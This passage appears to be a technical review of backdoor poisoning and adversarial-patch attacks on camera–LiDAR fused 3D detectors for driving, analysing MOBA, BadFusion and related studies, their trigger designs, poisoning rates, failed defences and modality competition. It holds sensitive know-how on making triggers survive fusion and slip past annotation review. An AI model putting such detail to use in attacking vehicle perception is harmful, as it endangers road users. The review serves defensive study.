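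An ordinary detector also draws some boxes slightly too small, so it might have an ASR well above zero under this measure. Without that baseline, an ASR of 65% or 69% on MVX-Net is hard to interpret, and Chaturvedi and colleagues give no poisoned mAP for the poisoning rates that produced those figures. The result at a 15% poisoning rate is more convincing because poisoned mAP was only 4.80%, so hardly any of those boxes can have been accurate.

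A low poisoned mAP is evidence of a backdoor only if the detector works well without the trigger. Chaturvedi and colleagues report a clean mAP of about 90% for the LiDAR-only detectors but none for MVX-Net. This matters because MVX-Net was used with an unfamiliar camera and a new calibration as well as an unfamiliar LiDAR. If the calibration was slightly off, MVX-Net would have matched LiDAR points with image features from the wrong places, and its boxes could have been poor on any car, with or without the trigger.

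Without the distance adjustment, MVX-Net's poisoned mAP was 26.41%, so it drew accurate boxes around at least roughly a quarter of the triggered cars in the new recordings. The model therefore did not fail completely on the new data, but without a clean mAP it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy was due to the trigger.

### The plate in the camera's view

The trigger was present only in the point clouds during training, but the camera could see the real plate during the test. The detector could not have learned the plate's appearance as a trigger, because no poisoned training image contained it. Still, an unfamiliar object on the rear window changes the image features there. This could have distorted the box further, or weakened the attack because the trigger's points now carried image features of the plate instead of the window.

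Chaturvedi and colleagues compared plates made of different materials but all disguised as the same kind of sign. They don't name the detector, but the coated plate's ASR of 95.91% is identical to the MVX-Net result. A copper plate had an ASR of 78.43%, an aluminium one 37.25%, and three versions printed on paper 46% to 51%. The plates looked similar to the camera, so most of the difference between the paper versions and the coated plate must come from the LiDAR. This is the best evidence in the study that the LiDAR part of the trigger caused the failure.

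The paper plates' ASR of about 50% is harder to explain. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe paper as non-reflective and conclude that looking like the trigger is not enough. However, in their table of optical properties, paper's diffuse reflection (the scattering of light in many directions) is much closer to the coating's than to aluminium's. The paper plates probably returned a patch of LiDAR points too, so their ASR doesn't isolate the effect of the camera image.

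A backdoored detector can also respond to objects that only resemble its trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained a LiDAR-only detector with a cargo bag as the trigger, then replaced the bag with a cardboard box. The detector still missed the car in 76% of the scans. On MVX-Net, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that random reflection strengths worked almost as well as simulated ones, with an ASR of 91.83%, and that a trigger without reflection strength reached 81.63%. The network seems to have learned mainly to respond to points in an unusual place. The paper plates may have activated the same response less reliably, or many of their successes may have been bounding boxes that were only slightly too small.

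Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report two tests that would separate these explanations. The first is to run the backdoored MVX-Net on the same recordings with the plate edited out of the images, leaving the trigger only in the LiDAR data. The second is to run an MVX-Net trained on clean data on the unedited recordings, to measure how much the plate disturbs a detector without a backdoor.

### Disappearance

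The extended version of *MOBA* reports a disappearance ASR of 58.33% and a 99.77% fall in mAP on triggered data for MVX-Net. The paper's table lists an ASR of 95.33% for VoxelNet. If both ASRs are correct, adding the camera reduced disappearance by 37 percentage points, which would be much stronger evidence of protection than any of the resizing results.

The text next to VoxelNet's table contradicts the 95.33% ASR listed for disappearance. Chaturvedi and colleagues write there that resizing had the highest ASR, at 93.87%, and that disappearance was more challenging but reduced mAP by over 95%. Most likely, the fall in mAP ended up in the ASR column. The arithmetic supports this, since no whole number of successes out of 49 or 50 gives 95.33%, while 28 out of 48 gives 58.33%.

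The version that Chaturvedi and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026 keeps both the table and the text that contradicts it. The text also misreports the results of two earlier LiDAR attacks. It gives 49.72% and 43.28% as their average ASRs across three detectors, but the table lists these figures as results for VoxelNet alone, with the two attacks the other way round. A mistake in the disappearance table is therefore quite plausible.

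VoxelNet's attack success rate (ASR) for disappearance is best treated as unknown. If 95.33% is its drop in mAP, the corresponding drop for MVX-Net is 99.77%, and that comparison shows no protective effect from fusion.

MVX-Net's mAP fell almost to zero, even though an ASR of 58.33% means that the detector still returned boxes for about 42% of the triggered cars. If all those boxes had been accurate, with no false boxes elsewhere, average precision would have been around 40%. Most of them must therefore have been too inaccurate to count, or have had lower confidence than many false boxes.

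It doesn't take a large error for a box to stop counting. *MOBA* gives no overlap threshold, so take the 0.7 that Parsons and Li use. Suppose a predicted box has the correct centre and heading, but each side is only a fraction $s$ of its true length. The smaller box lies entirely inside the true one, so their overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=s^3,\qquad s^3\ge 0.7\;\Longrightarrow\; s\ge 0.888$$

A box that is 12% too short in every dimension fails. A correctly sized box around a 4 m car also fails if it is more than about 0.7 m too far forward or back. Each failure lowers the score twice, because the box counts as a false detection and the real car counts as missed.

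In a similar case from the resizing results, the attack on PointPillars without the reflection estimate had an ASR of only 53%, but poisoned mAP was 0.20%. Many boxes that did not count as shrunken must have been wrong in another way.

A vehicle approaching the triggered car may still brake if the detected box is a metre out of place, but it has nothing to brake for if the box is missing. The ASR of 58.33% is therefore the more useful measure of how well the attack hid cars, while the fall in mAP measures how unreliable the remaining boxes were.

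Even so, something other than the camera may explain why MVX-Net still detected 42% of the cars. *MOBA* deletes boxes from the poisoned annotations. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues moved the boxes instead and used a camera-only trigger, and MVX-Net missed 90% to 95% of the cars. The lower ASR in *MOBA* could be due to the deleted boxes, the different trigger or the change from KITTI to new recordings. Only a VoxelNet result from the same test could show whether the camera helped.

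### Other fused detectors and other LiDAR-only attacks

*MOBA* tested only one fused detector, MVX-Net, and the same research group produced *BadFusion*. No independent replication appears to have been published. In their 2026 overview of backdoors in LiDAR detection, Parsons and Li describe only *MOBA* and *BadFusion* as attacks on fused detectors. They also list CenterPoint, a more recent LiDAR detector, among the models *MOBA* tested, but it was not one of the four models in that paper.

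*MOBA* compares its attack with a baseline that had an ASR of 63.26% on MVX-Net, but that baseline puts triggers in both sensors' data, so it is not a second test of a LiDAR-only trigger. The spoofing attacks on fused systems that Khan and colleagues review don't test one either, because they interfere with detectors after training.

The attack is also limited in practice because it depends on false annotations. Parsons and Li argue that an attacker often can't falsify annotations, because companies either review the ones they receive or produce their own. Pairing point clouds with camera images makes such a review easier. A LiDAR-only trigger leaves the whole car visible in the image, so a reviewer who projects the annotations into the image can see that a box is too small or missing. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the reviewer would have more than 500 altered scenes in which to notice the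 error.

Parsons and Li's clean-label attack avoids this problem and needed only 16 altered frames out of 3,260, each with a trigger on one car. That number isn't directly comparable with *MOBA*'s, because Parsons and Li fine-tuned an already trained detector, inserted the trigger digitally and used no camera.

A fused detector might resist this kind of poisoning better. In *MOBA*, the false annotation contradicts the clean image, so the detector can lower its training loss by ignoring the camera. In Parsons and Li's poisoned scenes, the image, the point cloud and the annotation all indicate a car, so ignoring the image would not lower the loss. When the trigger later appears next to a pedestrian, the camera still shows a pedestrian, and the detector may still use that evidence. No one has published a test of this on a fused detector.

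## Triggers present only in the camera image

The best evidence that fusion can weaken a backdoor comes from triggers in the camera image. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned the training images of the fused detector Focals Conv-F with ordinary triggers, and the attack success rate (ASR) was only 5% to 8%. When they adapted the trigger to the step that combines the two sensors, the ASR rose to 90.54%.

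The attacker in *BadFusion* changes images and annotations, leaves every point cloud clean and does not know the victim's architecture. On the road, the trigger would be a sticker on a car. *BadFusion* tests only triggers pasted digitally into KITTI images, not physical stickers.

### Why fusion discards much of an image trigger

Detectors that attach image features to LiDAR points use the image only where those points project onto it. Most pixels of a small trigger have no point projected onto them, which Chaturvedi and colleagues call trigger sparsity.

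KITTI's published specifications allow an estimate of how many LiDAR points hit a patch of 15 × 15 pixels, the size in the main experiments. The calibration matrix that ForceQuell, in *how kitti calibration matrix was calculated*, quotes on a programming forum gives a focal length of about 719 pixels. The patch therefore spans about 15/719 radians, or 1.20°, in each direction. The scanner that Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, describe has 64 beams spread over 26.8°, so neighbouring beams are about 0.42° apart. It collects about 1.3 million points per second and turns ten times per second. This gives each beam roughly 2,030 points per turn, or one every 0.18°. The expected number of points on the patch is

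$$N\approx\frac{1.20^\circ}{0.42^\circ}\times\frac{1.20^\circ}{0.18^\circ}\approx 2.9\times 6.7\approx 19$$

Geiger and colleagues also list an angular resolution of 0.09°, which would double the result to 38. The scanner would achieve that finer spacing at five turns per second, and Velodyne's *Real-Time 3D Lidar*, a data sheet for one version of the scanner, lists selectable speeds from 5 to 20 turns per second. The lower result is therefore more plausible for KITTI. Either way, only 8% to 17% of the patch's 225 pixels coincide with a LiDAR point.

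Chaturvedi and colleagues counted these pixels for their adapted trigger. Most patches had 25 to 35 of them, and the full range was 0 to 60. The typical count is probably above 19 because the adapted trigger sits where LiDAR points are dense.

The other obstacle is that the surviving pixels change from frame to frame, which Chaturvedi and colleagues call trigger inconsistency. Beams 0.42° apart land about five pixels apart in the image, so LiDAR points fall on about three rows of a patch 15 pixels high. These might be rows 2, 7 and 12 in one frame and rows 4, 9 and 14 in the next, after the car has moved slightly. If the trigger is a detailed, colourful pattern, the detector receives a different sample of it in each frame and has little it can reliably associate with the false box.

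Counting pixels probably overstates how much of the trigger is lost, because each image feature also reflects neighbouring pixels. *BadFusion* does not measure how much of the trigger remains in the features.

### Ordinary and adapted triggers

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared their trigger with three existing image attacks. OptimizedTrigger comes from image classification, while BadDet and UntarOD target 2D object detectors. All four attacks used a 15 × 15 patch and a 15% poisoning rate, and their goal was to shrink the predicted boxes of cars.

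| Attack | ASR on Focals Conv-F | ASR on EPNet | ASR on MVX-Net | Clean mAP on MVX-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptimizedTrigger | 5.45% | 95.45% | 49.49% | 18.90% |
| BadDet | 6.91% | 5.93% | 39.32% | 36.14% |
| UntarOD | 7.89% | 92.03% | 46.74% | 64.98% |
| BadFusion | 90.54% | 92.44% | 95.28% | 88.65% |

On Focals Conv-F, the ordinary triggers had almost no effect. Poisoned mAP stayed between 93% and 95%, close to the 94.83% that a cleanly trained model reached on clean data. The ASR of 5% to 8% may just be the share of boxes that shrink slightly after any change to the image.

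It is less certain that fusion caused the attacks to fail on Focals Conv-F, because Chaturvedi and colleagues did not train a camera-only 3D detector on the same poisoned images. The triggers may have been too weak for 3D detection. This is unlikely for OptimizedTrigger and UntarOD, which both exceeded 90% on EPNet with the same patch size and poisoning rate. BadDet failed on both detectors, so its failure on Focals Conv-F is weak evidence that fusion protects against it.

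BadFusion adapts its trigger so that more of it coincides with LiDAR points and the part that survives fusion looks similar in every frame. The attacker does not need the victim's LiDAR data during the attack, and a version that had this data did only one to two percentage points better on each detector.

However, the ASR of 90.54% on Focals Conv-F overstates the damage. Poisoned mAP was still 28.00%, so at most about 72% of the triggered cars can have had a seriously wrong box. Poisoned mAP was much lower on EPNet (8.30%) and MVX-Net (3.05%), so Focals Conv-F may have kept some resistance even to the adapted trigger.

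On MVX-Net, the comparison with ordinary triggers is weak because training with them sharply lowered the detector's accuracy on clean inputs. Clean mAP was 93.75% for a cleanly trained MVX-Net but 18.90% with OptimizedTrigger, and a developer would be unlikely to deploy such a model. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that the network learned to predict undersized boxes whether or not the trigger was present. The scores for OptimizedTrigger and BadDet are consistent with this, since adding the trigger raised mAP from 18.90% to 21.12% and from 36.14% to 48.21%, respectively. With UntarOD, the trigger lowered mAP from 64.98% to 37.57%, so the network had learned at least part of the backdoor. An ASR of 40% to 50% is weak evidence of how well fusion blocks a trigger when the detector shrinks boxes even without one.

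The BadFusion result on MVX-Net is convincing within the setting tested, with a clean mAP of 88.65%. Chaturvedi and colleagues kept the weights of MVX-Net's main image network, a 50-layer ResNet, fixed during training. The poisoned samples could not teach that network to recognise the trigger, but later layers learned to respond to the features it already produced. Freezing a pretrained image network, as TransFusion does on nuScenes, therefore does not guarantee protection against a camera-only trigger.

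Clean LiDAR data may make the backdoor harder to plant in a fusion detector than in a camera-only one. But adding a camera to a LiDAR-only detector creates the vulnerability, because a detector that never receives images cannot respond to a trigger in them.

### Why EPNet protects less

EPNet also attaches image features to LiDAR points, but it blends the features around each point's position in the image instead of reading a single location. The method is bilinear interpolation:

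$$F_I(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,F_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i=1$$

$F_1$ to $F_4$ are the image features at the four grid positions around the projected point $(u,v)$, and closer positions get larger weights $w_i$. A LiDAR point that projects just beside the trigger can therefore receive some of the trigger's features. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that this removes the sparsity problem for ordinary triggers, because pixels between LiDAR points also contribute.

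The explanation is plausible but untested. EPNet differs from Focals Conv-F in more than its interpolation, and no experiment trains EPNet without the interpolation. The explanation also doesn't account for BadDet, which should have benefited as much as the other two. EPNet's gate, which is meant to suppress corrupted image features, did not stop the successful triggers. The gate learns from the same poisoned samples as the rest of the network, so training does not teach it to block a feature that helps predict the false box.

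The adapted trigger had no advantage on EPNet, where OptimizedTrigger had a higher ASR and a lower poisoned mAP. The text of *BadFusion* obscures this. It describes the existing attacks as ineffective on all three detectors, then makes an exception for two of those attacks on EPNet. It also gives BadFusion's ASR on EPNet as 94.30%, but the table lists that number for the version with access to LiDAR data. The proceedings version that Chaturvedi and colleagues published at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024 has the same mismatch.

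The EPNet results also make it more plausible that ordinary image triggers would work on BEVFusion without adaptation, because BEVFusion discards even less of the image than EPNet does.

### How fragile the adapted trigger is

A larger trigger should survive fusion better, but on MVX-Net it did worse.

| Trigger size in training and testing | Poisoning rate | ASR | Poisoned mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
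| 15 × 15 | 15% | 95.28% | 3.05% |
| 15 × 15 | 20% | 91.52% | 5.69% |
| 20 × 20 | 15% | 62.44% | 45.34% |
| 20 × 20 | 20% | 84.03% | 47.23% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistency in how many of the patch's pixels survive. A 20 × 20 patch usually keeps 38 to 55 pixels, while the smaller patch keeps 25 to 35. The larger patch's range is wider, but the two are almost equally wide relative to the number of surviving pixels, so inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. They report one result for each setting, so some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

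*BadFusion* makes a similar argument about the poisoning rate. According to its appendix, going from 15% to 20% adds 800 samples, of which 342 have a typical number of surviving pixels for the smaller patch. But 5% of KITTI's 3,712 training frames is only 186, so the 800 samples may be individual cars. In that case, the paper's poisoning rate is a share of cars and can't be compared directly with a share of scenes.

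With the larger trigger, raising the poisoning rate from 15% to 20% increased the ASR by 22 points, while poisoned mAP barely changed. As in *MOBA*, many of the boxes counted as successful attacks must still have been accurate enough for mAP. At the 20% rate, this would be true of around 31% of the triggered cars.

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained MVX-Net with the 15 × 15 trigger and varied only the size of the test patch. The ASR was 90.06% at 10 × 10, where the estimate above gives about eight LiDAR points, and 97.38% at 30 × 30. A few points are apparently enough to activate a backdoor the detector has already learned. Learning it is harder because the training samples vary.

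A real sticker has a fixed size, so it covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. A 20 cm wide sticker would span about 14 pixels at 10 m and only seven at 20 m, which is smaller than any trigger in these tests. The digital results may therefore hold only at short range.

The adapted trigger is normally a single colour. When Chaturvedi and colleagues changed a few of its pixels to resemble an emoji or a decal, the ASR fell to 79.51% and poisoned mAP rose to 27.83%. The ordinary attacks still performed poorly when given a similarly uniform pattern. Their ASR on MVX-Net was 37% to 45%, and clean mAP remained at or below 35%.

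The choice of poisoned samples had an even larger effect. In the main experiment, Chaturvedi and colleagues picked samples so that the number of surviving trigger pixels followed a bell curve. With two skewed selections, the ASR fell to 87.01% and 60.57%, and clean mAP was 40.24% in the worse case. The attacker therefore needs more preparation for a fused detector than for an image model, including access to the point clouds that belong to the poisoned images. However, someone who republishes an altered public dataset already has those point clouds.

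The disappearance results are harder to interpret. In one variant, the poisoned annotations placed the car's box closer than the car was. With a 10 × 10 test patch, this variant had a disappearance ASR of 95.96% and a poisoned mAP of 44.53%. mAP could not be near 44% if only 4% of the boxes remained, so the two numbers must cover different sets of cars or use different criteria for a detected box. The results for the variant that moved boxes further away are consistent with each other, with an ASR of 89.93% and a poisoned mAP of 6.95% for the standard patch.

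*MOBA* does not settle these questions, because it uses BadFusion only as an adapted baseline with triggers in both sensors.

### Noise, compression and regularisation

Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested three defences against the resizing attack on MVX-Net, which had an ASR of 95.28% without a defence. The ASR was 94.94% when they added random noise to the images and 94.98% when they compressed them with JPEG at 60% quality. Clean mAP was slightly higher with either of these defences than without one.

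These results are unsurprising, because noise and compression mainly destroy fine detail, and a patch of one colour has almost none. The noise averaged zero and changed each pixel by at most 10 out of 255. Chaturvedi and colleagues also appear to have trained the detector on the altered images, which would have let it learn the trigger in its altered form.

The third defence, regularisation, is meant to erase the backdoor from the weights. A strong penalty on large weights first moves them away from their trained values, and fine-tuning then restores the model's accuracy. After this defence, the ASR was still 93.05% and the clean mAP was 87.22%. The appendix doesn't specify the fine-tuning data. If it was the original poisoned set, the detector could have relearned the backdoor during fine-tuning.

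*BadFusion* describes the three defences it tests as backdoor detection methods, but none of them detects anything. Each works on only the image or the model's weights, and none compares the image with the clean point cloud. Their failure therefore does not show whether a defence that makes this comparison would work.

### Clean detectors and camera-only patches

Unpoisoned detectors can also fail through the camera alone. In *FUSION IS NOT ENOUGH*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) computed printed patches that make fused detectors miss objects, without changing the LiDAR data. They attacked six detectors, including TransFusion and two unrelated models called BEVFusion. This is an adversarial-example attack that assumes complete knowledge of the finished model.

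In the final version, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, a patch of about 1 m² on a vehicle's rear lowered that vehicle's average detection score across the six detectors from 0.728 to 0.156. They counted scores below 0.3 as no detection. The score fell from 0.655 to 0.070 for TransFusion and from 0.714 to 0.219 for the BEVFusion described by Liu and colleagues. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

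Fusion gave limited protection in this test. The patch reduced the score by 79% on average for the fused detectors and by 90% for BEVFormer, a camera-only detector. Although clean LiDAR data showed the vehicle in every frame, the fused detectors scored it so low that the system would normally discard it.

A patch on the road affected the detectors much less uniformly. A 2 × 2.5 m patch lying 7 m ahead of the car lowered mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 on one BEVFusion model, BEVFusion-PKU, and from 0.886 to 0.553 on the other. The remaining four fused detectors were essentially unaffected. The often cited drop to 0.353 is therefore the worst result for a single model, while the fall in score to 0.156 is an average over all six.

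Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the image network. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, while most of the resistant detectors used a ResNet, whose features are more local. When they retrained one BEVFusion model with a ResNet, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. This suggests that a backdoor trigger for a detector with a Swin Transformer might not have to be on the car, although no one appears to have tested this on poisoned data.

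The test conditions were narrow. For each main result, Cheng and colleagues used a single driving scene, computing the patch on the first half of the frames and testing it on the second half. For the physical experiment, they photographed people beside a printed patch and substituted these photos for the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames. The pedestrians' scores fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but the LiDAR data still came from the original recording, so the printed patch was never captured by a camera and LiDAR together.

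The experiment shows that image features can override clean LiDAR data, which must happen for a camera-only backdoor to work. It found this in detectors that join bird's-eye-view maps or use object queries, two designs that *BadFusion* did not test. The score also fell from 0.734 to 0.177 for PointAugmenting, which attaches image features to LiDAR points.

Cheng and colleagues tailored a large patch to a detector with fixed weights, so their results do not show that a backdoor with a camera-only trigger would be easy to plant. A backdoor attacker has to get the detector to learn the trigger from a limited number of poisoned samples. The results also do not set an upper limit on what a backdoor could do, because poisoned training can increase the influence of the image features that the trigger changes.

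Cheng and colleagues did not attack late fusion, which combines the finished detections from each sensor, so that a camera patch reaches only the camera detector. They note that two publicly available driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, used late fusion and had not adopted the more advanced fusion networks from the experiments.

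## Whether training makes the model rely on the poisoned sensor

A fused detector may depend on the poisoned sensor only when the trigger is present, or it may also come to depend on that sensor more in ordinary driving. For a dirty-label attack with clean images, dependence under the trigger follows almost directly from the training data. Whether reliance also shifts in ordinary driving has to be tested, and the attack success rates and accuracy scores published for backdoored camera–LiDAR detectors do not settle it.

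### What the false annotations require

Suppose an attacker adds a LiDAR trigger to 15% of the cars in a training set, picked at random, and deletes their boxes. The images stay clean, so a triggered car looks like any other car to the camera. A detector that used only images could do no better than give every car a probability of 0.85. With the usual logarithmic loss, its average loss per car would be

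$$-0.85\ln 0.85-0.15\ln 0.15\approx 0.42$$

A detector that also responds to the trigger can give triggered cars a probability near 0 and the others a probability near 1, which brings the loss close to zero. Only the point cloud contains the information needed to tell them apart. Chaturvedi and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they extend *MOBA* to fused detectors. Their *BadFusion* poisons only the images, so there the false annotations can be identified only from the camera data. If each sensor had its own trigger, either trigger would be enough, so the network might learn only one of them.

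A large network could also memorise individual training images and reproduce their false annotations without using the trigger, but memorisation can't explain an attack that works on new recordings. The images can also partly indicate which cars are poisoned if the attacker does not pick them at random. For example, an attacker who puts the trigger on the rear window might poison only cars seen from behind. Even then, the image does not distinguish a triggered car from an ordinary one at the same angle.

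The argument does not extend to clean-label poisoning, where the detector can reach a low loss without learning the trigger at all.

### A small model of the detection score

A formula with invented numbers shows how a trigger can outweigh a clean camera:

$$s=4L+2C-3-wT,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

$L$ and $C$ are the LiDAR and camera evidence for a car, from 0 (none) to 1 (clear). $T$ is 1 if the LiDAR trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the trigger's learned weight, and $p$ is the probability that the detector reports a car.

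When both sensors clearly show a car, $L=C=1$. Without the trigger, the score is 3 and the probability is about 0.95. Adding the trigger with $w=6$ lowers the score to −3 and the probability to about 0.05. The camera still adds 2 points, but the trigger subtracts 6.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. On a triggered car whose box the attacker has deleted, each step raises $w$ by $\eta p$, where $\eta$ is the step size. On a clean car, $T=0$, so $w$ stays the same. The weight therefore keeps growing as long as the detector assigns triggered cars a noticeable probability.

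A larger camera weight does not prevent this. If the camera weight is $b$ instead of 2, a triggered car's score is $1+b-w$, so $w=b+4$ always brings it down to −3. With the other weights held fixed and many small steps added up, the training needed to reach a given $w$ from zero is

$$t=w+e^{\,w-s_0}-e^{-s_0}$$

in units of $1/\eta$, where $s_0$ is the score without the trigger. This gives about 26 for a camera weight of 2 and about 34 for a camera weight of 10. Making the camera five times as influential costs the attacker only about 30% more training on triggered cars. In this model, the camera can increase the amount of poisoned data needed, as *MOBA* tentatively suggests, but it can't set a limit on what the attack achieves.

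The model also shows that a detector can depend on the poisoned sensor when the trigger is present without relying on it more in general. Without the trigger, the term $wT$ is zero for any $w$, so a clean detector with $w=0$ and a backdoored one with $w=6$ give the same probabilities. For an otherwise clear view of a car, the probability is 0.73 if the camera evidence is missing and 0.27 if the LiDAR evidence is missing.

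However, the calculation holds the weights of $L$ and $C$ fixed, while real training changes all the weights at once. Early on, before $w$ has grown, the false annotations reduce both weights equally, because both sensors show a car that the annotations omit. If each weight fell by 0.5, the LiDAR's share of their sum would rise from 67% to 70%. Clean samples would raise the weights again, though not necessarily to the same ratio.

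The additive form also leaves out interactions between the sensors. A real network might learn to use a gate or attention weights to block the camera features when it detects the trigger, or it might learn to respond to the trigger only when the camera shows a car. The model also treats the trigger as either present or absent, while a real trigger returns a varying number of points and can resemble harmless objects. If a roof rack in the clean data produced $T=0.3$, a weight of 6 would lower that car's probability from 0.95 to 0.77. Clean samples would then push $w$ down, which would limit its size in practice. A single score also can't represent a box that is too small or in the wrong place.

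### Attacks on a detector that is already trained

An attacker who has no access to the training data can't raise $w$. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, define the attacker's problem as a search for the most damaging small change to the input. For an attack on the LiDAR data alone, it is

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\,c),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\gamma$$

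Here $\delta$ is the change to the point cloud and $\gamma$ is its maximum size. The detector's weights $\theta$ are fixed.

Suppose such a change can reduce the LiDAR evidence in the small model to 0 but no lower. With a camera weight of 2, the probability falls to 0.27 and the detector probably misses the car. With a camera weight of 6, the probability stays at 0.95. A fixed camera weight can therefore protect against a bounded attack, although in real networks a small change to the points may have a large effect on the evidence.

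Wang and colleagues tested bounded attacks on 2D detection, in which the detector draws boxes in the image. They built four versions of YOLOv4, a common image detector. One used only camera data, one used only LiDAR data converted into a depth map, and two used both. The early-fusion version stacked the depth map onto the image at the input. The late-fusion version combined features from two separate networks before the final layers, whereas CLOCs merges finished boxes.

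The test set had 202 frames from Waymo, a public driving dataset, with one frame from each validation sequence. On clean data, mAP was 36.1% for early fusion, 35.0% for late fusion, 32.2% for camera only and 23.8% for LiDAR only. When the attack changed one sensor's data, the fused detectors usually remained more accurate than the detector that used only that sensor. These results support the idea that a second sensor helps against input attacks, at least in 2D.

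The same study then tried adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct annotations to the training set so that the network learns to resist them. It often harmed the fused detectors. Training the early-fusion version on images altered throughout lowered its clean mAP from 36.1% to 20.0% and made it less robust even to image attacks, unless they were very strong. It also became much less robust to LiDAR attacks, although its LiDAR training data was unaltered. Training on altered point clouds helped early fusion against attacks on the whole point cloud, but usually made the detectors weaker against image attacks. Altering both sensors' data together avoided some of these problems and gave a slight overall gain.

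Changing one sensor's training data can therefore affect how well a fused detector withstands attacks on the other. This makes a general shift after poisoning plausible, but it does not indicate the direction of the shift. The detector lowers its training loss by ignoring the alteration in adversarial training, where the annotations are correct, but by responding to it in a dirty-label backdoor, where they are wrong.

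A detector can also resist an attack because it hardly uses the attacked sensor. On KITTI, LiDAR attacks had very little effect on the early-fusion version, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it used LiDAR even less there than on Waymo.

The advantage of fusion in 2D does not reliably carry over to 3D. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked a fused 3D detector through the image alone and made it miss real objects and report false ones, even though its LiDAR data was clean.

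### Why joint training can neglect a sensor

A network trained on two kinds of input may learn one well and the other badly, which researchers call modality competition. A backdoor trigger might worsen this imbalance by making the network rely more on the poisoned sensor.

Early evidence comes from video classification. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise human actions. Accuracy was 72.6% with video frames alone, 71.4% with frames and sound, and 70.0% with frames, sound and a measure of motion between frames. The joint networks could have matched the frames-only result by giving the other inputs no weight, but training did not produce that solution. They attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting, which happens at different rates for different inputs. When they reweighted the training signals to allow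 for this, accuracy with frames and sound rose to 75.8%. These results show that extra inputs can reduce accuracy, but they do not show that a network ignores one of them.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured neglect more directly. Their conditional utilisation rate is the share of accuracy that a network loses when it no longer has access to one input:

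$$u(B\mid A)=\frac{\text{accuracy with }A\text{ and }B-\text{accuracy with }A\text{ alone}}{\text{accuracy with }A\text{ and }B}$$

Their networks had a branch for each input, with connections between the branches. To measure the accuracy with one input alone, they replaced the information from the other branch with its average over the training data. A network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video relied almost entirely on depth, with a rate of 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth.

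Wu and colleagues propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest. But even when they fed identical data into the two branches, many networks relied mainly on one branch, and which one varied between training runs.

One of their experiments resembles poisoning. Each sample paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one. The colour nearly determined the digit in the training data but was almost useless for predicting it in the test data. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99% accuracy, while one trained on both reached only 45%. The easy colour clue had kept the second network from making proper use of the reliable grey images.

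Like colour, a trigger is an easy clue in one input, but it helps only with the poisoned samples, whereas colour helped throughout the training set. During training, a detector still benefits from using both sensors on the many clean driving scenes. The fall to 45% therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but it does not estimate the effect of a backdoor with a 15% poisoning rate.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that this kind of neglect occurs in a simplified classifier. Let $\Gamma$ measure how well the network has learned one input's feature for a class. Early in training, each step changes it roughly as follows:

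$$\Gamma_{t+1}\approx\Gamma_t+\eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1},\qquad q\ge 3$$

$A$ is roughly constant, and $q$ depends on the shape of the network's activation function. A feature that is slightly ahead grows faster, which increases its lead. With $q=3$, the same $A$ for both inputs, small steps, and starting values of 0.010 and 0.011, the weaker feature is still at about 0.10 when the stronger one reaches 1. The ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to about 10. By then the network can predict the class from the leading input, so the loss falls and the network learns little more from the other input.

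In the proof, the inputs compete separately for each class. The input with the stronger signal is more likely to win, but random starting weights can let the weaker one win. If this carried over to backdoors, LiDAR would win for the pattern "car with trigger", because the clean images contain no signal for that pattern. The inputs would compete separately for ordinary cars. The detector would then depend on LiDAR when the trigger is present, without relying on it more elsewhere. This extrapolates from the theorem, which does not cover poisoned data.

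Fused 3D detectors also differ from the classifier in the proof, which adds the outputs of two single-layer networks that both start from random weights. MVX-Net starts with a trained image network, and TransFusion trains its LiDAR network first, without images. Competition doesn't prevent these detectors from using the camera, since adding it makes both more accurate.

### How much clean detectors depend on LiDAR

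Researchers most often measure sensor dominance by withholding one sensor from a trained detector. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared fused 3D detectors on nuScenes-R, a version of nuScenes with simulated sensor failures. The six detectors not designed for missing sensors had an mAP between 0.0% and 0.2% without LiDAR, and between 54% and 62% without cameras.

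Other detectors in the comparison can work with either sensor. *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented an early one. The same year, Wang and colleagues designed UniBEV to run on both sensors or either one without retraining. Park and colleagues added their own detector, MoME, which has one decoder for LiDAR features, one for camera features and one for both. A small network called a router assigns each object query to one decoder.

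The table gives mAP in percent. For the last column, the simulation removed the LiDAR points inside each annotated box with 50% probability.

| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras | LiDAR points removed from objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 34.6 |
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 63.2 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 | not given |
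| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 66.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 67.0 |

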